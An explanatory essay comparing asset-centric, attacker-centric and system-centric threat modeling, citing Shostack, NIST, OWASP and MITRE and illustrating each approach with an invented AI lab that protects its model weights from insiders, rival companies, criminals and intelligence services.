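# Where Threat Modeling Should Start: Assets, Attackers or the System

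## What threat modeling is and the three places it can start

Threat modeling is the structured analysis of how attackers could harm a system and what to do about it. The system may be a piece of software, a company's network or a house. Software companies do it while designing a product, because changing a design costs less than changing code that customers already run. Microsoft has had written methods since 1999, when its employees Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote an internal document called "The threats to our products". This history comes from *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) by Adam Shostack, who was in charge of threat modeling there when he wrote it.

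Practitioners broadly agree on what threat modeling involves but disagree on where to begin. Some start with a list of the things worth protecting, some with the people who might attack, and others with a diagram of how the system fits together. The disagreement is older than today's AI industry, but it matters to the companies that build the most capable AI models because so much of the value of what they own is in one set of numbers, the model's weights, that a thief could copy.

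### The basic terms

*Threat Modeling* (Meier, Mackman and colleagues, 2003), a chapter of Microsoft's guidance on securing web applications, illustrates the vocabulary with a piece of jewelry in a house. The jewelry is an asset, something of value that a defender wants to protect or an attacker wants to obtain, alter or block. A burglar is the attacker. An open door is a vulnerability, a weakness that makes the harm possible. The threat is that the burglar walks in and takes the jewelry, and it exists even if no burglar ever comes. Locking the door is a control, which Meier and colleagues call a countermeasure.

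The assets an owner values are usually also the ones an attacker wants, but not always. The owner may care most about a box of family photographs that no burglar would bother to steal.

"Threat" is more confusing, because some security people use it for the person and others for the event. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a threat as a circumstance or event that could do harm, and a threat source as whatever brings it about. Using "threat" for the event and "attacker" for the person avoids most of the confusion.

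NIST also counts careless staff, failing hardware and natural disasters as threat sources. In its example, a server could go offline because an attacker flooded it with traffic, but also because of a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. Threat modeling concentrates on the deliberate causes. It makes sense to treat these separately because attackers, unlike accidents and natural disasters, adapt to defenses. They may wait, pick a weaker target, use more resources, or change their method, which NIST calls threat shifting.

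For NIST, risk combines how likely a threat is to occur with how much harm it would cause. *Your Security Plan*, a guide for ordinary people by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), uses the word for likelihood alone. It gives the example that a building might collapse in San Francisco or Stockholm, but the risk is far greater in San Francisco because it has earthquakes.

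### Four questions

Shostack reduces threat modeling to four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why he worded them as he did.

For the house, the answer to "What are we working on?" is a floor plan with the doors and windows marked, and perhaps the tree that reaches the bedroom window. For software, it is often a data-flow diagram, which shows a system as outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them, though Shostack accepts a whiteboard sketch. He prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to conclude that it must analyse everything, including parts it finished long ago and cannot easily change.

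The burglar is one answer to the question "What can go wrong?" Shostack thinks leaving the word "threat" out of the question reduces arguments over terminology and lets more people join in.

Shostack asks "What are we going to do about it?" rather than how to fix the problem, because a fix is sometimes the wrong response. In risk management terms, the owner can mitigate the risk by fitting a better lock, eliminate it by selling the jewelry, transfer it by insuring the jewelry, or accept it by deciding that a theft would be bearable.

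"Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether anyone had found threats and filed them as bugs. It now also covers whether the people involved found the exercise worth repeating. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which fifteen practitioners including Shostack put together, the standard is only a "good enough" job. Shostack says the group had beginners in mind.

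The "we" in these questions was a late change from "you", which sounded to Shostack like a consultant addressing a client. He came to regret that "we" presumes the analysts are making the system and can ask a colleague how it works. In *Who Are "We"?*, he considers people who cannot, such as someone subject to a traffic camera or someone whose abusive partner has the password to the smart lock. For them he proposes other questions, which begin with what somebody else has delivered and end with whether to use it at all.

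None of the four questions mentions an asset or an attacker. The first is about the system, as one might expect of a framework developed at a software company. But a team answering "what can go wrong" could still look for problems by starting from the assets, the attackers or the system.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

The disagreement over where to start is partly about what "threat model" means. In his 2008 paper, Shostack describes two uses of the term without ruling on which is correct. Someone who asks "what's your threat model?" wants to know whom or what you fear, while someone who asks to see your threat model wants an analysis of a design. He classes the first as a way of eliciting requirements, meaning what the system has to withstand, and the second as a way of examining a design that already exists, at least on paper. In a magazine column from the same year, *Reinvigorate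 your Threat Modeling Process*, he adds that people at Microsoft almost always meant the second.

A complete answer to the first question can be a few words long. Shostack + Associates' *Helpful Tools* (2014), an appendix to Shostack's book on threat modeling, gives typical answers such as someone with an ordinary user account on the machine, someone with physical access to the site, or your internet provider. A threat model in the second sense usually includes diagrams, lists of threats and tables that tie threats to controls.

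Both senses are in current use, and reputable organisations teach each of them. EFF tells its readers that threat modeling means working out what they need to protect and from whom. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, defines a threat model in its *Threat Modeling Project* as a structured representation of all the information that affects an application's security. People who have learned different definitions can easily misunderstand each other. Suppose a company's head of security says the threat model is a foreign intelligence service, and an engineer objects that there is no threat model because nobody has drawn the payment system. Each is right by their own definition. The engineer then draws the system and lists forty threats, and the head of security asks whether the threat model includes bribed employees. The engineer points to the entry on tampering with the database,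 but that entry records what could happen to the database and not who would do it, so it doesn't answer the question.

This confusion also affects where people think threat modeling should start. Someone who takes "threat model" to mean a statement of whom you fear will start from attackers almost by definition, while someone who takes it to mean an analysis of a design can't begin until somebody draws the design. Each may think the other is skipping the actual work.

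When Kohnfelder and Shostack proposed that software vendors publish their threat models, Mavaddat welcomed the aim in *Should We Publish Threat Models?* but replied that people must first clarify what a threat model is.

### Three places to start

The 2008 paper also notes that threat modeling can be asset-centric, attacker-centric or software-centric. System-centric is the more general name for the last, since that approach also works on things other than software.

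Most people already use all three approaches at home. In his magazine column, Shostack observes that householders think about their valuables (jewelry, irreplaceable photographs), the building (walls, picture windows, a tree that is easy to climb) and burglars. The approaches differ in which of these comes first and gets the most attention.

An asset-centric team lists what is valuable and then considers how an attacker might compromise each item. Shostack's examples of assets are a database of customers' credit cards and a file of encrypted passwords. The team often estimates or ranks risks too. The usual complaint is that the list grows into an inventory and the team never starts the analysis.

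An attacker-centric team asks who might want the assets, and reasons from what those people are able to do to how they would do it. This can mean estimating an attacker's money, skill and motives. Makers of mass-market software find that hard, Shostack notes, because the same program may run in a school and in a defence ministry, and the two have different enemies. (The school and the ministry are illustrations; his point is about broad deployment.)

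A system-centric team draws a diagram of the system and asks what can go wrong with each part, often using STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat.

No complete method stays inside one of these boxes. Meier and colleagues open with assets, and their later steps show how quickly the other two enter:

1. Identify the assets.
2. Sketch the architecture.
3. Break the application down into its data flows, entry points and trust boundaries, the lines where data or control passes between parts with different levels of trust.
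4. Identify the threats, keeping an attacker's goals in mind.
5. Document each threat.
6. Rate the threats by likelihood and damage.

Only the first step is about assets as such. Methods that start with the system also cover assets and attackers. In Microsoft's diagram-first method, the data stores hold the things an asset list would name, and Shostack describes the trust boundaries as the places to expect an attacker's first foothold. EFF's guide has no diagrams and starts with assets and then adversaries, but it still has readers note where each asset is, who has access to it and what stops everyone else, which amounts to a small model of the system.

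The labels also overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches*, an undated training page, describes the attacker-focused approach as looking at entry points and emphasizing the protection of critical assets. Its definition of the asset-focused approach is nearly the same.

NIST distinguishes threat-oriented, asset-oriented and vulnerability-oriented analysis, and states that all three involve the same activities in a different order. Vulnerability-oriented analysis begins from known weaknesses, so it is related to the system-centric approach but not identical to it. The dispute is therefore about order and emphasis, but it still matters. NIST warns that the starting point can bias the results, so that some risks are never identified, and suggests repeating the analysis from a second starting point.

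### An invented AI lab

The differences are easier to see in an example more complex than a house. The AI lab described here is invented and much simpler than any real one.

The lab makes a language model, which consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers. A program runs the model on a huge quantity of text, measures how far off its predictions are, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Inference is the use of the finished model, when the weights stay fixed and the computer combines them with a customer's text to compute a reply. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable machines can run the model without the lab.

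Two outside parties deal with the system, a researcher and an API customer whose software sends requests to the model over the internet. The researcher works for the lab but still counts as outside, because in a data-flow diagram that category covers whatever the system's makers do not control, including people. The three processes are the training job, the inference service that answers customers, and a key service that hands out the key to the lab's encrypted weights. Three stores hold the weights, the code and the training data. Eight flows connect these parts.

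| From | To | What travels |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Code | New and changed programs |
| Code | Training job | The training program |
| Training data | Training job | Text to learn from |
| Training job | Weights | The finished numbers |
| Weights | Inference service | An encrypted copy of the numbers |
| Key service | Inference service | The key that unlocks the copy |
| Customer | Inference service | Requests |
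| Inference service | Customer | Replies |

That makes sixteen elements, near the low end of the 10 to 150 that Shostack reported for a typical diagram at Microsoft.

Suppose someone adds a few lines to the training code that send a copy of the model's weights outside the organization. A team that starts from assets lists the weights, asks which parts of the system handle them, finds the training job, and works back to the code it runs. A team that starts from attackers might picture a rival company that has bribed a researcher, ask what a researcher can change, and reach the code that way. A team that starts from a diagram of the system takes the arrow from the researcher to the code, asks what tampering there would do, and follows the arrows forward to the weights.

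All three teams find the same threat, but each also notices different things. The asset team has probably noticed that the inference service holds a second copy of the weights. The attacker team may have realised that the rival doesn't need to bribe anyone if it can steal a researcher's password. The diagram team will eventually reach the arrow from the customer and ask what happens when a flood of requests overwhelms the inference service, which would hurt the lab even if no weights were stolen. Given enough time, each team could find the others' threats as well, but meetings usually end before then.

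## Starting from assets, and the objection that it produces an inventory

Most organisations have some idea of what they most need to protect, so it seems natural to list those assets first and then ask how an attacker could get at them. In *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, Shostack grants that this looks like common sense, but his main objection is that a list of assets does not lead a team to threats. How much that matters depends on what the team does with the list, and two published procedures, one from Microsoft and one from NIST, use such a list quite differently.

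### Microsoft's web-application guide

Meier and colleagues meant the six steps in their guide, which Microsoft has since retired, for software in development or already running. Their instructions for the first step, identifying assets, are two sentences long. They ask the team to identify what it needs to protect, which could be anything from a customer database to the availability of a website. They offer no test for what belongs on the list or for when it is finished.

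The invented AI lab might list its weights, its code, its training data, and its customers' requests together with the replies.

In the second step the team writes down what the application does, draws its architecture and lists its technologies. Descriptions of normal use help because they suggest misuse. Meier and colleagues describe a personnel system in which employees update their own details, which should make the team wonder whether one employee could change another's. At the lab, researchers change the training program as part of normal use, which raises the question of whether anyone else would notice a bad change.

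The third step is to break down the application. The team marks data flows, trust boundaries, entry points and any code with special privileges, then works through ten areas where applications tend to be weak, such as authentication, cryptography and logging. The lab's obvious entry points are the customer's connection and the place where researchers submit code. Meier and colleagues also include internal entry points, in case an attacker gets past the external ones. At the lab, that means the key service, which customers never contact.

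The team does not look for threats until the fourth step. Architects, developers, testers, administrators and security staff gather at a whiteboard and either apply STRIDE to each part of the design or go through a prepared list of common threats. When the lab's team reaches spoofing, the first STRIDE category, someone may ask whether another program could pose as the inference service and request the key to the weights.

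So the threats come from the diagram and the checklist, as the two that Meier and colleagues write up in full show. In one, an attacker listens to network traffic and picks up login details, and the target is the process that authenticates users. In the other, an attacker types database commands into a user-name field, and the target is the component that fetches data. The first step doesn't suggest listing either kind of target, so a team that skipped it would still have found both threats.

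The order is also odd because the team lists assets in the first step but doesn't look at the design until the second. Meier and colleagues remark in the third step that an application's design determines its tangible assets, so the first list can only be provisional.

### NIST's data-centric draft

The more recent procedure gives the asset much more to do. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a NIST draft also known as SP 800-154, describe a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defense for selected data within a system. The important word is "selected". The team doesn't list everything of value. It picks one set of data and follows four steps:

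1. Identify and characterise the system and the data of interest.
2. Identify and select the attack vectors to include in the model.
3. Characterise the security controls that would mitigate those attack vectors.
4. Analyse the resulting threat model.

Characterising the data takes more work than naming it. The team records every place where the data is supposed to be, including storage, network connections and the memory of running programs, and how it moves between them. The team also records who and what has authorised access, and which security objectives matter. The candidates are usually confidentiality (nobody reads the data without permission), integrity (nobody alters it without permission) and availability (it is there when someone needs it).

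An attack vector is a distinct route by which an attacker can reach a target. There are generally too many to analyse, so the second step includes selecting some. In the third step the team considers, for each vector, what a control would achieve, what it would cost, and how much it would reduce convenience or speed. In the fourth step the team compares the results so that the organisation can decide which controls to adopt.

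Suppose the lab chooses the weights as its data and confidentiality as its objective. Five of the lab's sixteen elements handle the weights directly. They are the training job, the store, the inference service and the two flows that connect them. A first pass might look like this:

| Where the weights are | Attack vector | Possible control | Cost of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the training job | A researcher adds code that sends a copy outside | A second researcher approves each change | Slower research |
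| Flow from the training job to the store | Someone on the internal network records the traffic | Encrypt the connection | Some extra computing |
| Store, and the flow from it to the inference service | Someone copies the encrypted file and tricks the key service into releasing the key | The key service checks which machine is asking | More work whenever the lab adds machines |
| Memory of the inference service | A customer's request exploits a programming error and reads the memory | Run the part that handles requests separately from the part that holds the weights | Slower replies |

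The team produced a rough but real threat model by starting from an asset. Following the weights also led them to the researcher, the code, the key service and the customer. But they did not find any of the four attacks by considering the weights alone. They first had to work out where the weights go, which meant drawing part of the system, and then needed somebody who knew what attackers do to programs and networks.

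The table omits the flood of requests that could take down the inference service, because the team asked only about the confidentiality of the weights. This gap comes from choosing the data as the asset, and the lab would need another pass to cover that threat.

Souppaya and Scarfone's guide is very probably still a draft, a decade after NIST published it in March 2016. NIST took comments until mid-April of that year and announced in January 2025 that it planned to finalise the guide, but at the end of May 2026 it still listed it as an initial public draft. No final version appears among the documents NIST published between 19 August and 19 November 2026, or in its *News & Updates* from 27 July to 4 November.

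### A list with no attacks in it

Teams often go straight from listing assets to asking what it would mean for each asset to lose each of the three security objectives. For the invented lab, this produces twelve entries.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone copies them | Someone alters them | Someone deletes them |
| Code | Someone learns the lab's techniques | Someone changes the training program | Researchers cannot get at it |
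| Training data | Someone leaks it | Someone plants misleading text in it | Someone destroys it |
| Requests and replies | Someone reads them | Someone changes them on the way | They do not arrive |

The lab should want to avoid all twelve, but none of them is an attack. "Someone copies the weights" doesn't specify who copies them or how. It covers a researcher with malicious code, a customer who exploits a programming error and a thief who tricks the key service, and each of these needs a different control. An engineer couldn't start work on any of the twelve from the table alone.

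Filling in the table also requires no knowledge of the lab. A competitor with different machines, different staff and no key service would write the same twelve entries. The two companies would have different vulnerabilities, so the table can't contain them.

An inventory of assets can still be a starting point. Meier and colleagues describe attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into the things that would have to happen for the attack to succeed. In their short example, an attacker who wants login details can get them if the application sends them over the network unencrypted and the attacker is running software that monitors the network. Any cell in the lab's table could be the goal at the top of such a tree. Under "someone copies the weights", one branch would require the attacker to get both the encrypted file and the key. But to write that branch, the team has to know that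 the lab encrypts the file and that a separate service holds the key, which it would learn from the system diagram rather than the list of assets.

### Three meanings of "asset"

Part of the trouble is that "asset" has more than one meaning. In *Assets, Again*, Shostack distinguishes three types: things you want to protect, things attackers care about, and stepping stones, which attackers take only because they lead to something else.

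The three meanings of "asset" overlap, but they produce different lists. The lab wants to protect its reputation for keeping customers' requests private, which no attacker can steal and sell. An attacker may want the lab's computers to mine cryptocurrency, which might not occur to a lab that is thinking about its research. The key that unlocks the weights is a stepping stone to them. If one person at the meeting calls the key the lab's most important asset and another says it has no value in itself, since the lab could issue a new one tomorrow, both are right. They mean different things by "asset", and arguing about it will not help them find threats.

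Stepping stones also explain how a list of assets turns into an inventory. The first two types are limited by what somebody values, but almost anything in an organisation can be a stepping stone to something else, so someone listing all three types has no principled place to stop. For example, a researcher's laptop gives access to the code, the password gives access to the laptop, and the help desk can reset the password.

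Published definitions do not settle which meaning is right. OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling* uses the second meaning, things an attacker would be interested in. Meier and colleagues define an asset as a resource of value and add "a system resource", which covers nearly every component. The draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, the web standards body, defines an asset as something valuable and gives the elements inside a threat model as an example. By that definition, the lab's diagram already contains sixteen assets, and the word no longer distinguishes one element from another.

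Shostack (2014), in *Architecting for Success*, the last chapter of his book on threat modeling, objects to calling everything in the diagram an asset. He argues that people then have to make an extra mental effort to say "asset" where they would naturally say "computer".

The same book has ready-made lists of assets for people who insist on them. Packt's *Assets*, an online copy, opens with a request to consider the risks of asset-centric modeling first. The lists cover laptops, phones, web servers, firewalls and log servers, as well as people, including executives, their assistants, janitors and food-processing staff. Shostack adds that it is more correct to consider people as resources. A large company could tick nearly every item and would end up with a rough inventory of its equipment and staff.

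### No direct line from assets to threats

Even with the definitions agreed, Shostack does not think a list of assets helps much. In a passage of his book that he repeats in his reply to reviewers, he says there is "no direct line from assets to threats" and no prescribed set of steps for getting from one to the other, so a team with a list still needs another method to find threats. At best, discussing assets produces things to look for in a model of the software or of the organisation's operations, so the team may as well start by making the model. Assets may help rank threats afterwards, but in his view that is no reason to start with them.

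For some software, even listing the assets is difficult. A graphics library, which other programs use to open or draw images, holds no money or customer records, and its developers might struggle to name any asset other than the library itself. Yet an attacker could construct an image file that exploits an error in the library and takes over the computer of whoever opens it. The developers could list "our users' computers" as an asset, but so could the developers of any other library, and the entry would not direct them to the code that reads image files. A sketch of the system with an arrow for a file arriving from a stranger would direct them to that code.

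The graphics library may seem like a special case, so Shostack's main example is a retail bank, which ought to favour his opponents. The bank's money is clearly an asset, since the bank wants to protect it and attackers want to steal it. The money also seems to be in one place, because it really moves between accounts only in the general ledger, which is often still on a mainframe. An asset-centric team would presumably start with the ledger.

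But Shostack says that a bank has essentially two types of system, those that routinely touch the ledger and the desktops and laptops people use for daily work. The first group includes the website that shows customers their balances, the systems for transfers between banks and for credit cards, and the programs that calculate tax. Several layers of control may separate one of these systems from the ledger, but it is still connected. Some systems that sound read-only can also move money. A tax program, for example, may have to withhold part of a payment.

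A team that lists every place with access to the ledger therefore ends up with essentially a model of the software. This takes more work than modeling the software directly, because the team has to bring in people who can explain the business processes and add a layer to the model showing how money moves.

Shostack has worked on threat modeling for financial institutions, and he says his example is simplified, but not dramatically. He does not name a bank or count the systems in one, so the example rests only on his experienced judgement. Still, I expect most people who have worked with a bank's computers would recognise it.

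The example also depends on the choice of asset. A ledger exists for other systems to use, so it is about as connected as an asset can be. If the bank were instead worried about its merger plans, kept in one folder that six people could access, tracing the asset would take an afternoon and leave nearly all of the bank's software out of the model. How closely a frontier lab's weights resemble the ledger therefore depends on how many of the lab's systems handle them.

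The extra layer showing how money moves has drawbacks, but it can also help reveal problems. If one clerk can both create and approve a payment, the software may be working exactly as its designers intended. A diagram of programs and databases could easily miss this problem, while someone following the money would probably notice it.

### The people doing the work

Shostack's other argument is about how the exercise feels. In *Architecting for Success*, he borrows the psychologist Mihaly Csíkszentmihályi's idea of flow, complete absorption in a task that is neither too easy nor too hard. He calls flow the most important test of a threat modeling method, because people who are anxious or bored find fewer threats.

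Shostack thinks an asset list fails this test for developers because most of them never make one in their ordinary work, whereas they do draw on whiteboards. The threat modeling tool he built at Microsoft therefore starts with a diagram, partly so that people have something finished early on. On his blog, Shostack + Friends, he had earlier described how he came to this view. Highly motivated early adopters had created the previous tools for people like themselves, and the tools then went to people who were not used to thinking about their software in terms of assets and entry points.

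This argument is plausible, but it rests on what Shostack saw while training and supporting developers, and he designed the alternative. He warns in his chapter that people who invent a threat modeling method are too proud of it to assess it well, and he recommends structured experiments as a partial remedy. The argument also doesn't apply to everyone, since a hospital manager may find a data flow diagram as alien as a programmer finds a list of assets.

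*Assets, Again*, the later post, gives an example of what worries Shostack. He quotes a process that someone sent him for comment, which calls for "thoroughly describing the assets", including infrastructure, software, protocols and data storage. The team must then identify and classify the organisation's network devices, servers, endpoints and applications, and work out the role of each in the business.

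Shostack replies mostly with questions. He asks why protocols are assets, what the classification is for, and whether the operations team could model the infrastructure separately so that everyone else can assume it works. He allows that the team may need to understand the business processes at this stage, but wants a reason. He also asks what the value of thoroughness is and how thorough the team has to be. His remedy is the first of his four questions, "what are we working on?" A team that isn't working on the infrastructure can leave it to somebody else.

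The quoted instructions do describe an inventory. They would keep a large company busy for months, and they don't mention an attacker. But it is less clear that assets are to blame. The process introduces its list as part of a "system model", and a team could waste the same months diagramming every network device and server. The mistake is to begin without limiting the scope, which can happen whether a team starts from assets or from the system, although a word as broad as "asset" makes it easier.

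### Peterson's reply

Gunnar Peterson, a security consultant who reviewed Shostack's book, had no objection to a software-centric method at a software company, but he had doubts about using one for banks, healthcare companies and supply chains. He thought it was simpler to get people's attention in those settings with assets such as accounts, confidential data and suppliers' access. Shostack quotes his doubts at length.

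His reasons were that talking about assets engages more of the organisation and makes it easier to connect the resulting threats to their impact on the business.

The first reason is strongest when people outside the engineering department hold the important knowledge. A ward manager cannot explain how a hospital's record system authenticates its users, but can describe what happens to patients if the records are unavailable for a day. If the meeting opens with a data-flow diagram, the ward manager may not attend another. The second reason applies after the analysis. A report that the key service does not check which machine is requesting the key will mean little to a finance director, who can more easily act on a report that an outsider could copy the weights.

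Nweke and Wolthusen (2020), in *A Review of Asset-Centric Threat Modelling Approaches*, make a similar case. They say most businesses clearly understand their objectives and the assets they need to protect, and are likely to know how a successful attack would affect them, so asset-centric methods are the obvious choice. They offer this as the reason for their review and do not test it. Their argument is also compatible with Shostack's bank, whose managers know that they hold money but, he says, have no idea how their systems fit together.

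Shostack agrees with Peterson that assets are a great tool for linking threats to business impact. In his experience, though, they come up after the team has found a problem in the software, when people discuss how serious it is. He puts the remaining disagreement down to audience, and says that whether to start from assets "depends who you are". Consultants who work for senior managers may have to start from the money, because following it through the business is the only way to learn how the systems connect, and they will have to report back along the same path. He thinks people who build software should start from the software, which they know best.

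Shostack excuses developers from thinking about assets first partly because business analysts, architects and project managers translate the business's requirements, including its assets, into software requirements for them. He is therefore assuming that someone else has already considered what is valuable. Developers with such colleagues can safely begin with a diagram, but a company of eight people may not have them, and then nobody considers what is valuable unless the developers do.

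### What is left for the asset list to do

The main objection to starting from assets is that listing them does not reveal threats. This objection holds up well, and the methods labeled asset-centric seem to support it. Nweke and Wolthusen name four of these methods as the most widely used.

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, has seven stages. The team looks for threats only in the fourth, after setting business objectives, identifying the system's assets and breaking the system into its parts. Trike assesses the risk to each asset, but Nweke and Wolthusen observe that the analyst must fully understand the whole system to do this, which is very challenging if the system is large. DREAD, which came from Microsoft, scores threats that a team has already identified, and researchers often use it with STRIDE, which helps find them. OCTAVE, a method for whole organisations,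 comes closest to going directly from assets to threats. In its first phase, the team builds a threat profile around each critical asset, using what staff know about the organisation's security practices. The team then examines the infrastructure for weaknesses in a separate phase.

Some textbooks have moved assets later in the process. O'Reilly's *A Worked Example*, an appendix to a threat modeling book, has readers identify the objects in the system, then the flows between them, and then the assets of interest.

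Assets still help a team decide which threats to deal with first. Suppose two programs have the same flaw, which lets an outsider read one file. In the first program the file is the canteen menu, and in the second it is the key to the weights. STRIDE would classify both flaws as information disclosure, and the two parts of the diagram might look identical. The team needs to know what the files are worth to decide which program to fix first.

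That knowledge is hard to turn into a rating. Meier and colleagues first calculate risk as the probability of a threat multiplied by its potential damage, each on a scale of 1 to 10. As they point out, a near-certain nuisance (10 × 1) then scores the same as a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 10). Teams also tend to disagree about the numbers, so Meier and colleagues go on to recommend DREAD, which gives a threat 1 to 3 points for each of five qualities: damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Totals of 12 to 15 are high, 8 to 11 medium and 5 to 7 low.

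An obscure flaw might let a very skilled attacker occasionally copy the lab's weights out of the inference service. It would score 3 for damage. The attack is hard to repeat, carry out and discover, so it would score 1 on each of those three qualities. It would also score 1 for affected users, because copying the weights does not interrupt anyone's service. The total is 7, which is low. Meier and colleagues give 12 to their own example of an attacker who picks up passwords from network traffic.

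The lab could lose its most valuable asset to a threat that its rating system ranks last. Damage is only one of the five qualities in DREAD, so an asset's value can add at most 3 points out of 15 under that heading. Meier and colleagues allow teams to add their own questions, which would help a little. Nweke and Wolthusen report that DREAD proved fairly subjective and gave inconsistent results, and that Microsoft had stopped using it in its development process by 2010, although others still use it widely. A team that wants its assets to determine its priorities would do better to decide first which losses it could not survive, then treat any credible route to one of them as urgent, whatever its DREAD total.

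Shostack would reply that the team can do this at the end, once it has some threats to rank. He is right about priority, but someone has to set the scope before the analysis begins. "What are we working on?" settles the scope for a team with a project, but not for a head of security who is responsible for three hundred systems and has the staff to examine ten of them this year. OCTAVE has the organisation identify the information that matters to it and confine the risk analysis to the most critical assets. Souppaya and Scarfone go further and confine it to a single set of data. Neither approach requires a complete inventory. The head of security needs five or six assets that the company's managers agree on, and a rough idea of which systems handle them.

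## Starting from attackers

How well a team should protect its important assets depends on who wants them. A lock that keeps out a bored teenager may delay a professional burglar by only a minute. Some teams therefore start with the people who might attack.

Bodeau, McCollum and Fox (2018), in *Cyber Threat Modeling*, a survey for the US Department of Homeland Security, describe this approach as modeling the threat first and then applying it to a particular environment. In practice the team takes four steps:

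1. Choose the attackers to consider.
2. Write down what each one wants, what resources it has and what access it starts with.
3. Work out the routes each could take from that access to what it wants.
4. Check the defences on each route against an attacker with those resources.

For the second step, Bodeau and colleagues use three headings that also appear in NIST's risk guide: capability, intent and targeting. Capability covers methods, resources and useful relationships. Intent includes the effect the attacker wants to have on the system (such as altering data), the purpose behind it (such as making money) and the risks the attacker will accept. Targeting is how deliberately the attacker picks victims. A burglar who tries every door in the street may carry the same tools as one who has studied a single house for a month, but they call for different precautions.

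The fourth step fills a gap in the asset team's work on the invented lab. That team proposed that a second researcher approve every change to the training code, but did not consider whom this would stop. It would probably stop a disgruntled researcher acting alone, but it might not stop an intelligence service that has recruited both researchers or noticed which researchers approve changes without reading them.

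A team that starts from attackers still has to think about the system, as it would if it started from assets, because it can't tell what access an attacker has without some idea of how the system is built.

### Personas and catalogues

A team can describe typical attackers in short written portraits called personas. *Threat Modeling: A Summary of Available Methods* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called Persona non Grata, which introduces technical experts to someone who might misuse their system and describes that person's motives, skills and goals. For the lab, one persona might be a researcher who has accepted a job elsewhere, leaves in a month, can still change the training code and feels that colleagues took credit for her work. The team then uses each persona to list what that person might do.

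Shevchenko and colleagues report that the method is easy to adopt, gives consistent results and raises few false alarms, but tends to find only some types of threat. The results may be both consistent and narrow because all the participants are thinking about the same few attackers.

Security Cards take almost the opposite approach. The deck has 42 cards in four groups, covering the effects on people and the attacker's motives, resources and methods. The motives include money, politics, boredom, religion and self-promotion. Shevchenko and colleagues say teams using the cards find almost every type of threat, along with many false alarms. In 2018 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University combined the two in a hybrid method. A team using it draws ideas from the cards, then discards any persona that has no realistic way to attack.

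Personas and cards help a team imagine who might attack, but they contain little about how real attackers behave. For that, many teams use ATT&CK, which the US research non-profit MITRE (2026) describes as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at some stage, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as sending staff a fake login page. A procedure is the specific way a particular group carried out a technique. ATT&CK also records which techniques investigators have attributed to which groups. The security vendor SCYTHE counted 178 groups in version 19, and 222 techniques with 475 sub-techniques in the part covering ordinary business networks.

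A team that fears a particular group can look up the group's recorded techniques and check its own defences against each one. A team with no particular group in mind can look up techniques by the technology it uses, but this produces a long list. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a MITRE research programme, did this for a sample design with 20 parts and obtained 251 techniques and 441 sub-techniques. Like a long inventory of assets, a list of 692 entries doesn't show the team where to begin.

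The center made the material manageable by choosing an attacker. It based a discussion exercise on the 2022 attack on a Ukrainian electricity company by Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. Sandworm moved through the company's network and sent unauthorised commands to the equipment that controls the power supply. Participants could then discuss whether their defences would have held at each stage of a real attack.

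The catalogue can contain only behaviour that somebody noticed and reported, so the Center for Threat-Informed Defense wants teams to combine it with attacks they work out using STRIDE, PASTA or attack trees. The Center's guide, by Schechter, Ballard and colleagues (2024), explains how to add ATT&CK to an organisation's existing threat modeling method. The guide is organised around the four questions, and ATT&CK mainly helps with "what can go wrong?"

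PASTA is hard to classify. Nweke and Wolthusen count it among the asset-centric methods, but Shevchenko and colleagues say it has an attacker-centric perspective and produces an asset-centric result.

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Its techniques include planting misleading examples in training data and sending a model many requests to imitate it. ATLAS draws on demonstrations by researchers as well as real attacks, partly because there have been fewer real attacks to record. For the invented lab, it would draw attention to the training data and the customer's connection, which an ordinary catalogue of network intrusions might treat as routine. Intel, which has its own method for matching attacks to AI assets, has criticised ATLAS. The boundary between ATLAS and ATT&CK is becoming less clear. Version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026)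 page dates to October 2026, added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and techniques that target or use AI.

### Three attackers and one lab

Suppose the invented lab chooses three attackers and fills in a description of each.

| | State intelligence service | Rival company | Criminal gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | A copy of the weights | The lab's research ideas | A ransom |
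| Resources | Years of time, specialists, software flaws that nobody else knows about | Money, and experts who understand the research | Rented tools, and many other possible victims |
| Starting access | None, but it can recruit or place someone | A customer account, and friends among the researchers | A password bought from another criminal |
| Wants to avoid | Discovery, since it will want the next model too | A lawsuit | Weeks of work on one victim |

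The intelligence service could use any of the routes to the weights that the asset team found, so the lab's main task is to test the proposed controls against a stronger opponent. Having the key service check which machine is requesting a key would stop someone who has only copied the encrypted file. But a patient intruder could take over one of the recognised machines, so the lab also needs a way to detect when one behaves oddly.

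The rival company wants techniques and design know-how, which are in the code, in documents and in people's heads, so it has no interest in the key service. It might steal the code, but it might find it easier to offer a researcher a job, which is usually legal and which encryption can't prevent. It could also use its customer account to study the model's replies for hints about how the lab trained it.

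Thinking about the rival also shows that the lab's diagram is incomplete, because researchers must discuss their ideas somewhere and none of the sixteen elements is a messaging system. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at frontier AI companies.

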